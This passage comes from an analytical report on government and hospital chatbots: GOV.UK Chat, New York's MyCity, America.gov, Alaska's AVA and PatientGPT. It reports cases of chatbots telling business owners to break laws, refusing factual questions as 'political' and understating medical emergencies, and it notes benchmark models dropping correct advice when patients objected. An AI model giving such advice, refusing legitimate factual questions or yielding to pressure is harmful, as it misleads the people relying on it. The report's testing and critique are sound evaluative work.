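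| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay their winter fuel payment? | No, followed by a suggestion to check the income threshold | Partly right: the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income | LITRG |
| How does tax on rental income work? | The first £1,000 is tax-free, with the reporting limits and the registration deadline | Right but incomplete: nothing on choosing between the £1,000 allowance and actual expenses, or on mortgage interest | Which? |
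| How do the new digital tax reporting rules work? | The types of income, thresholds and dates | Right, and detailed | Which? |
| How can someone reduce the inheritance tax on their estate? | Refused, even after the tester rephrased the question | No answer | Which? |

The answer about the house is the most worrying, because it shows that even a clear question can get a wrong answer. A reader would also struggle to spot the error, since it seems natural that a gift produces no gain to tax. The person might give away a second home that had gained £100,000 in value and learn of the tax only afterwards.

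The winter fuel answer contained the right information but could still mislead. It opened with a confident "No" and didn't suggest checking the threshold until later. LITRG points out that someone who reads only the first line could reach the wrong conclusion. A pensioner with £3,000 of other taxable income would be over the limit. It is hard to know how GDS's assessors would have scored this answer, since it included both the threshold and the correct link.

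*GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports further complaints from the tax expert Dan Neidle, who told *The Times* that the chatbot had given misleading answers about capital gains tax and about who qualifies for tax-free childcare.

LITRG's tests suggested an accuracy below 90%, but it gives no percentage and says its sample was much smaller than the government's. In a 20-question test, for example, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get four or more answers wrong about 13% of the time, so a poor result could easily be bad luck. Testers may also choose questions they know are tricky.

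But both findings could be correct, because the 90% is an average across all topics. If a third of the questions concerned tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right, it would need only 95% on everything else to reach 90% overall. GDS could settle this by publishing the chatbot's accuracy on each topic. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot uses general guidance and not the tax authority's manuals, which set out the rules in more detail. That is a reason to expect more errors on harder tax questions.

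Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. When Which? asked about inheritance tax, the chatbot said in one reply that its draft had failed its content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. The screening should work this way, but someone who gets such a reply may instead ask a commercial chatbot that has no such limits.

### Advertising the chatbot as reliable

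The government made little use of what GDS had learned about overconfidence when it announced the chatbot. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), calls the chatbot's answers or information "reliable" eight times and doesn't mention that they can be wrong. But the official user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the chatbot experimental, explains hallucination and tells people to double-check. Many people will have heard the promise of reliable answers before they opened the app and saw the warning.

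The warning had become shorter by then. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, August 2026) explains that the designers condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its possible errors into one because phone screens have less room. New users now see three screens, one of which says that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. GDS believes the shorter version is just as clear. But the finding that almost 80% of participants understood the risk dates from 2024, when the warnings were longer, and GDS has not published a newer figure.

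The designers also removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages and applied the new GOV.UK branding to make the chatbot distinct but recognisably part of GOV.UK. Users said it felt more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be. GDS responded by trying not to overstate what the chatbot can do, though in the same post it calls the risk of inaccuracy "small". That seems an understatement when one answer in ten is below the standard, and the post's description of the three screens doesn't mention telling users the accuracy rate.

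GDS plans to bring the chatbot to the GOV.UK website, which has a far larger audience than the app. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (GDS, 2025) also describes experiments with handing users over to departmental staff and letting the chatbot carry out simple transactions. A handover could help people whose questions depend on their own circumstances. Transactions would make mistakes more serious, because users can now read the linked page before acting on an answer, but a chatbot that fills in and submits a form could act on its own error.

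## How have other government chatbots failed?

GDS spent more than two years testing GOV.UK Chat before officially launching it. New York City opened a chatbot to business owners in October 2023, and in March 2024 journalists found that some of its answers would have led owners to break the law.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a website the city had built to bring its services together. In its press release, the city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

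On 29 March 2024, the investigative outlet The Markup published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Its reporters had asked New York City's chatbot questions a small business owner might ask. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal there, with rare exceptions for landlords.

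Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked one of the questions, and all ten got the same wrong answer. This suggests that the chatbot got that question wrong at least 70% of the time. An owner who asked again to be sure, or had a business partner ask, would probably have gotten the same wrong answer.

The city's own website stated the voucher rule correctly. According to Quartz, the site explained that discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The press release may therefore have been right to call the city's pages trustworthy, but the chatbot's answers didn't always match them.

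Kevin Kim, who ran New York City's department for small businesses, told a public panel in March 2024 that the chatbot had "garnered trust" and that the government could not risk losing it even once. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes him from a recording. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, saw that trust as a danger. "There's a different level of trust that's given to government," he said in Offenhartz's *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024), adding that officials should consider the damage if someone followed the chatbot's advice.

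### What the stronger disclaimer changed

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, conceding that it was "wrong in some areas" but arguing that new technology improves when users find its problems. This defence treats the public as testers. Unlike a typical tester, though, a restaurant owner who asks about tips may not know the right answer and may act on a wrong one.

The city also rewrote the disclaimer and made it more prominent. The old version warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one called the chatbot a beta product and said its answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". It told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice and to double-check them against the links provided.

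These instructions were an improvement, because anyone who followed them on the voucher question could have found the right rule. But the new wording dropped the word "harmful", and owners could not learn from either version how often the answers were wrong or on which subjects. The chatbot also remained on the city's official website, and its purpose was still to tell owners what the rules required, even though an owner who took the disclaimer literally could use the chatbot only to find links.

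The chatbot's answers could contradict the disclaimer. When The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

Offenhartz reports that the chatbot kept making errors after the city strengthened the disclaimer. It suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and informed customers. The answer about pregnancy is more dangerous because an employer who doesn't know the law could believe it, while most readers would reject the answer about cheese.

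A New York City spokesperson defended the chatbot, saying it had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). That may well be true, but business owners couldn't tell from the disclaimer which answers were wrong.

### What the auditors found

Besides changing the disclaimer, the city changed the chatbot itself. In September 2024, the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, told a public hearing that the chatbot had moved from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4 and had new controls on its answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers but also seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. In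 March 2025, the city extended the chatbot beyond business to general city services.

In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, which examined the chatbot. (It dates the launch to September 2023, a month earlier than other accounts.) When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again and got a detailed answer. It also failed on a question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" but answered when they changed the end to "for 5 year old kid". The auditors note that this kind of failure may most affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

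The city's technology office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions asked, they put accuracy for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The difference matters less if the unrecorded questions got no answer.

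The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. The city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly what the same 50 ratings come to:

50 / 70 ≈ 71%

50 / 2,200 ≈ 2.3%

Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong. The city counted everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied, while the auditors counted only the 3% who left one. Ratings also miss the most harmful errors. Someone who gets no answer knows the chatbot has failed and may click thumbs down, but a landlord who is wrongly told that accepting vouchers is optional may click thumbs up.

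A better way to find such errors is to ask questions whose answers are already known. The auditors recommended structured tests of this kind to expose the chatbot's flaws. The technology office replied that it already ran them, but supplied only a one-page summary of a 2023 test. According to the New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), the office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. Officials also told the auditors that they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing, although it had been public for two years. Without an end date, the beta label gives users little assurance that the errors are temporary.

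The city closed the chatbot because of its cost as well as its quality. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible saving, at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and put up a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended". Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city's wider oversight of AI was still incomplete that September, when the state comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

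### How many owners acted on the errors?

Nobody has measured this. The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how many questions went without an accurate answer. At about 1,100 questions a month and the auditors' accuracy range, the number would be

1,100 × 0.073 ≈ 80 to 1,100 × 0.152 ≈ 167

a month. Some of those people probably got no answer, and others would have checked or never acted. The worst period was probably early 2024, before the upgrades, but there is no comparable accuracy figure for it.

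A wrong answer may also harm people who never used the chatbot. If it leads an employer to keep part of the staff's tips, the staff lose money that the employer gains, at least until someone complains. The employer therefore has little reason to check the answer. An official answer might also make it easier for the employer to dismiss a worker's objection.

Such harm would be hard to trace, because a complaint about stolen tips would name the employer, who might never mention the chatbot. The city could have asked a sample of users for permission to contact them a month later, then checked whether they had followed the chatbot's answers. The journalists showed that the chatbot gave dangerous advice under the city's name, but without such a study they could not show how much of it people followed.

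### America.gov's changing answers

The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It answers questions with information from official sources, using Gemini, a model from Google, and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company. Reporters soon asked it about claims that President Trump often makes, and many of its answers contradicted him.

On the morning of the launch, Legum (2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*) asked the chatbot about grocery prices, and it answered that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claims. The Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, and the chatbot replied that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome. Weissert (2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*) reports that the answers began to change while Trump was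 still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the election again, and when asked whether Trump had been impeached, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". By the afternoon it was refusing Legum's question about groceries, and by the evening it was answering such questions again.

On Wednesday the chatbot began refusing again. At about 9.15 am, Lotz asked it who had won the 2020 election, and it declined to provide "political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). That same morning, it told a colleague of Lotz's in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims* (Leeman, 2026) reports that CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale also got refusals early in the day, then answers more detailed than Tuesday's. By the afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again too.

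The chatbot's answers seem to have depended on how a question was worded. On Wednesday the chatbot told Leeman that whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history was a matter of opinion. The same day, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it cited official price data to reject the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

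### Did someone order the change?

Some coverage goes further than this evidence. The headline on Weissert's report says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, and Legum describes the chatbot as censored. The Straits Times, however, reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House's statement promised only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

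David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. Election questions may be borderline cases, so chance could determine whether the model treats each one as political. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one person could see an old reply while another sees a new one.

These explanations fit the mixed results on Wednesday morning better than the change on Tuesday. Several reporters got direct answers at first, but then the chatbot refused questions on several subjects, each time calling the question political. This suggests that someone changed the chatbot's instructions or filters during the launch. However, reporters are more likely to publish a striking answer than a dull refusal, which could make the change look sharper than it was.

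Even if someone did change the instructions, the White House may not have ordered it. An engineer who saw the screenshots spreading might have tightened an existing rule against political content without asking anyone. Fuller answers may have returned because the rule had blocked more than its author intended, or because officials backed down after the criticism. A dated record of every change to the instructions, with the name of the person who approved it, would settle the question.

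### When the institution chooses the answer

A government normally wants to correct a wrong fee in its chatbot's answers, but it may not want to correct an answer, or a refusal to answer, that benefits it. The official name could then give authority to what the institution wants people to believe, even when its own records contradict it. More testing by the institution wouldn't solve this, because the chatbot would be working as intended.

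Refusals are especially hard to judge. They contain no false statement, so an accuracy score may not count them as errors, and they give users no advice to follow or reject. But a refusal can mislead. Someone who asks whether officials found widespread fraud in 2020, and is told that this is "political commentary", may conclude that there is no official finding, even though the answers Dale received on Tuesday had drawn on official federal information.

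Governments also have good reasons to keep a chatbot out of politics, as GDS does with GOV.UK Chat, because few people would want a passport service to recommend a candidate. A rule to keep it out of politics should separate opinions from facts in public records, and apply equally whether the facts help or embarrass the government. Outsiders could test this by asking matched pairs of questions many times over several days, such as whether inflation rose under one president and whether it rose under the next.

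An official chatbot can also make a statement seem to come from officials who never approved it. After the launch, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared the chatbot's answer about Biden's victory and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The joke at Trump's expense worked because the answer appeared on the government's website, so Trump's opponents could also use the government's authority.

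The government is extending these services. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management launched a chatbot for data on the federal workforce in October 2026 and planned to integrate it with America.gov. Lotz reports that the next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, will let people complete forms and applications, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. A refusal to help with these tasks could harm someone more than a refusal to answer a question about an election.

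### What Alaska's courts caught before release

Alaska's court system took longer than planned to release its chatbot because testing kept turning up errors. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, helps people with probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The court developed it with LawDroid, a legal technology company. Thomson Reuters describes it as a retrieval system that draws on the court's existing material.

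The developers wrote 91 test questions about probate, according to the AI Incident Database. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that the chatbot inferred incorrect legal principles in early tests, and that the team then vetted all the material the chatbot could use. According to an NBC News report quoted on Slashdot, the chatbot also suggested contacting the alumni of a law school in Alaska for legal help, but Alaska has no law school. The chatbot was supposed to use only the documents it had been given, but it went beyond them with every model the team tried.

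Testing also revealed a problem that an accuracy score would not measure. People who tried AVA said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the developers removed the chatbot's condolences.

Alaska's court system planned to build its chatbot, AVA, in three months, but the project took more than a year. The court had hoped that AVA would match what staff tell people at its self-help centre, but it settled for less, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*. The headline of NBC's report, *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (Perlo, 2026), presents the delays as a failure. They could equally be a sign that the testing worked, since the team found that AVA had invented a law school before any bereaved families were misled. The court released AVA in January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage,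 2026).

A test of 91 questions still has limits. If a particular kind of error affects 5% of the questions people ask, 91 randomly chosen questions will almost certainly reveal it. If it affects 1%, the chance of missing it altogether is

0.99⁹¹ ≈ 40%

Alaska's task was also easier than New York's. AVA covers one legal procedure, while MyCity's chatbot had to cover topics from housing to composting. MyCity's chatbot also started with an older model. In 2024, Los Angeles's chatbots used carefully selected content and no language model, according to Offenhartz. A chatbot that only repeats approved text can't invent a law school, but it can help only with questions that someone has anticipated.

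### Five kinds of failure

A single wrong answer can fit more than one of the categories below. For example, ThePrint reports that in April 2024 MyCity's chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the wage had risen to $16 that year. The chatbot may have retrieved an old page, or the model may have relied on older training text. Outdated text can't explain the error about housing vouchers, because that rule dated from 2008.

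| Failure | Example | How a user could notice | How to find it in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | MyCity: landlords don't have to accept tenants on rental assistance | Read the city's page on the subject | Ask questions with known answers |
| Outdated source | MyCity: the minimum wage is $15, after it had risen to $16 | Check a page with a recent date | Repeat the test whenever a rule changes |
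| Answer outside scope | AVA, before release: ask the alumni of an Alaskan law school for help | Look for the school | Ask questions that the approved documents don't cover |
| Inconsistent answer | MyCity: no information about business rubbish, then a detailed answer | Ask the same question twice | Repeat each question and vary its wording |
| Answer altered by the institution | America.gov: Biden won, then a refusal, then Biden won (a deliberate change is likely but unproven) | Compare the answer with earlier ones | Have outsiders keep dated copies of answers and compare them with changes to the instructions |

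## How safe are the chatbots hospitals give their patients?

Unlike GOV.UK Chat and New York's MyCity chatbot, several hospital chatbots read the patient's medical record before answering, and some can book an appointment. EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance* cites a June poll by Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents to businesses. In the poll, 60% of consumers trusted an AI agent in their doctor's secure portal, and 20% trusted one on a public chatbot or general health website. The question combined a doctor's name with a secure portal, so some of that trust may concern privacy rather than accuracy.

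Patients could be right to trust the hospital's version more. Hospitals have explained in some detail how these chatbots work, but have said much less about what happens to the patients who use them.

### What the chatbots do

K Health, a New York company, built PatientGPT. Hartford HealthCare (2026) launched a test version in its patient portal in March for adults in Connecticut. Novant Health in the Carolinas followed in July (Pennic, 2026, *Novant Health Partners with K Health to Launch AI-Enabled 24/7 Virtual Primary*). Atlantic Health (2026) began a gradual launch in New Jersey in August.

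*Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role in patients’ health* (Palmer, 2026) describes two modes in Hartford's version. In the first, it answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base, sometimes adding details from the patient's record. When patients ask about their own symptoms, as they did in about a third of early tests, it switches to an intake mode. It then asks questions based partly on fixed clinical flowcharts, and its tone becomes brusque. It ends by recommending an emergency room, urgent care, a telehealth visit or the patient's own doctor. If it recommends emergency or urgent care, it will not answer anything more.

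Sutter Health first tried Emmie, the chatbot from the medical-records company Epic, with fewer than 100 people. Reid Health (2026) tried it with staff before offering it in May to patients, who have to switch it on in their account settings. Emmie can explain a test result or what a doctor said at the last visit. If a parent asks about a child's pink eye, it can also add them to the queue for a telehealth appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*.

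Vanderbilt Health's assistant has a narrower task. It runs on an OpenAI model, asks a patient a few follow-up questions and drafts a message to the care team. It retrieves Vanderbilt's triage protocols and national nursing guidelines to decide what to ask, but it doesn't give medical advice. The patient can edit the draft or send the original wording.

| Chatbot | Main uses | Limits | Who sees the conversation |
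|---|---|---|---|
| PatientGPT at Hartford | General questions, test results, symptoms, booking | No diagnosis or prescribing; stops after recommending urgent or emergency care | Clinicians can read summaries; reviewers read a daily sample |
| Emmie at Sutter and Reid | Questions about records and general wellness, booking | Patients at Reid must switch it on | The care team can't see it |
| Vanderbilt's assistant | Drafting a message to the care team | No medical advice | The care team gets whatever message the patient sends |

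### How much extra trust do these features justify?

Access to the patient's record probably improves a chatbot's answers. If someone taking the weight-loss drug Mounjaro asks PatientGPT about gut pain, its answer refers to the prescription, whereas someone asking ChatGPT may not think to mention the drug. Trevor Berceau, a director of research at Epic, told TechTarget that using the patient's chart made "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, though the article gives no figures.

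But records have gaps, because not all of a patient's doctors share their notes. A patient who got a prescription at an outside clinic may assume the hospital's chatbot has it on record and so not mention it. People are less likely to make this mistake with an ordinary chatbot, since they know it doesn't have their records.

Limits on what a chatbot may do also reduce the risk, though by less than "does not diagnose" suggests. PatientGPT still advises people how soon to seek care, and telling someone that a symptom can wait until Monday is a medical judgement. Vanderbilt's assistant avoids most of this risk because a clinician writes the reply. If the assistant asks a poor question, the result is usually a less useful message.

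Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that a chatbot able to send patients to a local doctor is "structurally safer" than one with no backup. It may also help that PatientGPT refuses to continue after recommending emergency care, because the patient can't then argue it out of the recommendation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing chatbots, found that the weakest ones sometimes withdrew a correct recommendation when the patient objected.

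A handover only helps patients whom the chatbot recognises as needing one. The patient most at risk is someone with a serious illness who is told it's safe to stay at home, and that patient may never be handed over. Epic keeps conversations with Emmie private because some patients turn to chatbots when they are embarrassed about a symptom, so the patient's doctor wouldn't find the mistake by reading the conversation either.

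### What Hartford's tests found

Hartford tested PatientGPT by red-teaming it, which means testers deliberately tried to make it fail. Palmer reports that the preprint on these tests gave a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios. The chatbot sometimes underestimated how urgent symptoms were, directed patients to the wrong kind of care or invented clinical details.

The study didn't specify what the high-risk scenarios were, so outsiders can't tell whether 8.5% is a good result. Adam Rodman, a doctor in Boston who studies clinical reasoning, said the figure wasn't abnormal for red-teaming, and that a very low one would suggest the testers hadn't tried hard enough. Testers look for hard cases, so the figure doesn't mean that 8.5% of patients get dangerous advice. However, Laurah Turner, who works on AI in medical education at the University of Cincinnati, expects real patients to be messier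 and less predictable than test cases. They could trigger errors that no tester thought to look for.

Hartford also owns part of K Health, so it has a financial interest in the product it tested. That is a good reason to publish the test cases, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

*PatientGPT debuts at Hartford and may push health systems to improve care*, an unsigned summary from The Gentle Light, gives a different figure. It says an internal Hartford study found high-risk failure rates of about 5.9% for PatientGPT and 52% for general models. This is much weaker evidence than the preprint. Even if both PatientGPT figures are right, they might come from different versions of the chatbot or different cases. A lower failure rate is evidence of improvement only if testers gave both versions the same cases and counted failures the same way.

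In March, Hartford ran a pilot of 400 real conversations, and a clinician monitored each one. K Health's co-founder Ran Shaul said it revealed no apparent safety issues and that "we think we passed the test". (Padmanabhan Premkumar, who runs Hartford's medical group, put the number of interactions analysed at 200, according to Cheney (2026), in *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* The two men may have been describing different studies.)

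A pilot of this size says little about emergencies. If a third of the 400 conversations concerned the patient's own symptoms, that makes about 133. Suppose that 5% of those, or about seven, were true emergencies. If the chatbot mishandled 8.5% of emergencies, the chance that it would get all seven right is

0.915⁷ ≈ 54%

So a chatbot with that failure rate would be slightly more likely than not to finish the pilot without mishandling an emergency. The 5% is invented, but a higher share wouldn't help much. With 14 emergencies, the chatbot would still have about a 29% chance of mishandling none of them.

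The pilot was closely monitored, but clinicians now review only about 20 random conversations a day, while a separate AI agent reviews every conversation. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a serious error, the clinicians would see one about every 50 days. Catching rare errors therefore depends largely on the AI reviewer, which could miss the same warning signs as the chatbot. The number of conversations will also grow, since Hartford plans to invite more than a million adults by the end of 2026, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026).

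Turner asked how Hartford would learn about a patient whose symptoms the chatbot underestimated and whose conversation no reviewer flagged. Reading more conversations might not be enough, because bad advice can look reasonable if the patient left out the crucial symptom. But Hartford, unlike OpenAI, could check whether patients who were told to wait turned up in its emergency rooms within three days. That would miss anyone who went to another hospital, but it would measure harm more directly than reviewing conversations.

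None of these tests shows whether patients were better off. They don't show how many people got treatment sooner, made a needless trip to hospital or stayed at home when they should have gone. Palmer wrote in April 2026 that the benefit of hospital chatbots to patients was "largely unknown".

### Is ChatGPT any safer?

A hospital's chatbot can make mistakes and still be a better choice than a commercial one. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied each case in 16 ways, for example by adding a relative who played down the symptoms. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reports that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

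The chatbot did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In borderline cases, the odds of its recommendation changing were about 12 times higher when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

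This 52% can't be compared directly with PatientGPT's 8.5%, because the two tests used different cases and may have defined failure differently. OpenAI may also have improved its product since. Hartford could make a direct comparison possible by letting outsiders put the same 60 cases to PatientGPT.

A chatbot can also have a good overall score but be poor at triage. On *PatientAgentBench*, published in July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% for safety but passed only 36% of the triage tests. To do well on triage, a chatbot had to ask two or three well-chosen questions and consider the patient's risk factors together before recommending a level of care. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60%, so a hospital can't assume that a more capable model will be better at triage. PatientGPT's flowcharts might make up for this weakness, since they don't leave every question to the model.

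### What happened when people used the models

In the largest test with members of the public, people got little benefit from models that did well when tested alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

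Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered, and the researchers checked the conditions against lists from four other doctors. Each participant did up to two cases, which gave 600 responses per group.

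The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases, without a human user.

| Model | Full case: named a relevant condition | Full case: chose the right action | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one, which puts its share at a little under half. Participants with a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right in 20%. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

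Some of the loss occurred because users didn't give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important details, though seven of those users supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

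The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but participants left roughly half of those suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

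These chatbots carried no hospital's name. Much of the benefit was lost when participants did not accept correct suggestions. A trusted name might have made them more willing to accept those, but it could equally have made them more willing to accept the 66% of suggestions that were incorrect.

### Does the result still apply?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now very old. Current models have more medical knowledge and are better at asking for missing details. Hospital chatbots can also use the patient's record and, in PatientGPT's case, the flowcharts, both of which help with incomplete information. The trial therefore doesn't show that someone using PatientGPT today has only a one-in-three chance of identifying the problem.

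The participants weren't ill, either, but were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms and decide what to type. A person in pain knows more about it than a written case can convey and has a stronger reason to answer follow-up questions, but may also be frightened and unable to think clearly. The comparison with the models alone was also somewhat unfair to the human users, since real patients never give a model the complete description a doctor would.

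The trial's finding about how to test chatbots will probably stay relevant longer than its accuracy figures. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Their results on a particular case also did not predict how well people would do on it. Multiple-choice medical questions were a poor predictor too, with models scoring above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of their users got the answer right.

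A hospital can test its chatbot thoroughly and still not know whether patients are safe using it. Epic's automated tests for Emmie can find many faults before any patient encounters them, but they can't measure how often patients leave out a symptom, misunderstand the answer or ignore it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji similarly concludes that the real test for these systems will be real-world triage.

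Hartford could run such a test fairly cheaply because it plans to invite its patients in stages. If it chose at random whom to invite first, it could compare their emergency visits, delayed diagnoses and costs with those of people still waiting. Vanderbilt is tracking how patients use its assistant and whether they get replies sooner, which is a good measure for a tool that only drafts messages.

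### Two earlier health chatbots

Even a trial with real users applies only to the version they used. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally gave only prepared replies. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa to the public. The company running the software later added generative AI, a change the association said it was not consulted about. In May 2023 the association took Tessa offline after users reported that it had recommended cutting calories and measuring body fat, which was dangerous advice for the people likely to trust an eating-disorder charity.

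In April 2024, the World Health Organization launched S.A.R.A.H., a talking avatar that gave advice on healthy living. It ran on GPT-3.5, and journalists soon caught it making mistakes. It said that an Alzheimer's drug was still in trials, although US regulators had approved it the year before, and it invented clinics in San Francisco. The WHO had warned that answers might be inaccurate. Newer models would make fewer such errors, but Tessa's problem could recur whenever a supplier updates a hospital's chatbot without repeating the tests.

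### Bringing patients back to the hospital

Hospitals are open about wanting their chatbots to bring patients to their own services. Atlantic Health calls PatientGPT and its new virtual clinic a "digital front door", and patients can go from a question to a same-hour appointment in a few clicks. Palmer reports that Hartford plans a version that would let new patients sign up for primary care. K Health also benefits because, according to Hartford HealthCare, its platform combines the chatbot with a national network of providers.

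There is a good medical case for this. TechTarget cites early data showing that 42% of people who use an AI chatbot don't follow up with a doctor, and some of them presumably should. Offering them an appointment is more useful than telling them to find one. A hospital that already has the patient's history can arrange an examination, and the doctor may see the results of earlier tests. Premkumar told Palmer that patients are better off connecting to a health system they trust than to "a random chatbot".

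A hospital can have a financial interest in its chatbot's advice, because it earns money from many of the visits the chatbot recommends. According to polls reported by PBS, about three in ten people who turned to AI about their health did so partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. If a hospital's chatbot sends them to a paid appointment they don't need, they lose money by trusting it. If they suspect a sales pitch, they may ignore a recommendation for an appointment they do need. A hospital that gets a fixed payment per patient can have the opposite interest, because it saves money when people stay at home.

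Steering patients toward visits is hard to detect because recommending a visit is often the cautious thing to do. Suppose a chatbot recommends visits to 30 patients in 100, and independent doctors reading the same conversations would recommend them to 20. The ten extra recommendations could come from caution or from the hospital's interest in filling appointments. Where the chatbot sends patients would be better evidence of steering. Caution can explain why it tells someone with a sore throat to see a doctor today, but not why it offers only the hospital's own telehealth service when a nearby clinic would be cheaper.

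## Do warnings and AI labels correct misplaced trust?

GOV.UK Chat tells new users that AI can make mistakes, and MyCity's disclaimer told business owners to double-check its answers. Notices like these can carry four different messages:

- "This is an AI" corrects someone who thinks an official or a nurse is typing.
- "It may be wrong" can lower an inflated estimate of how accurate the chatbot is in general.
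- "This answer is uncertain" tells the user which answers to doubt.
- "Here is the source" gives the user a way to check.

An AI label or a general warning is the same on every answer, so it can't show which answers are wrong. It can still help if it leads people to check the answers.

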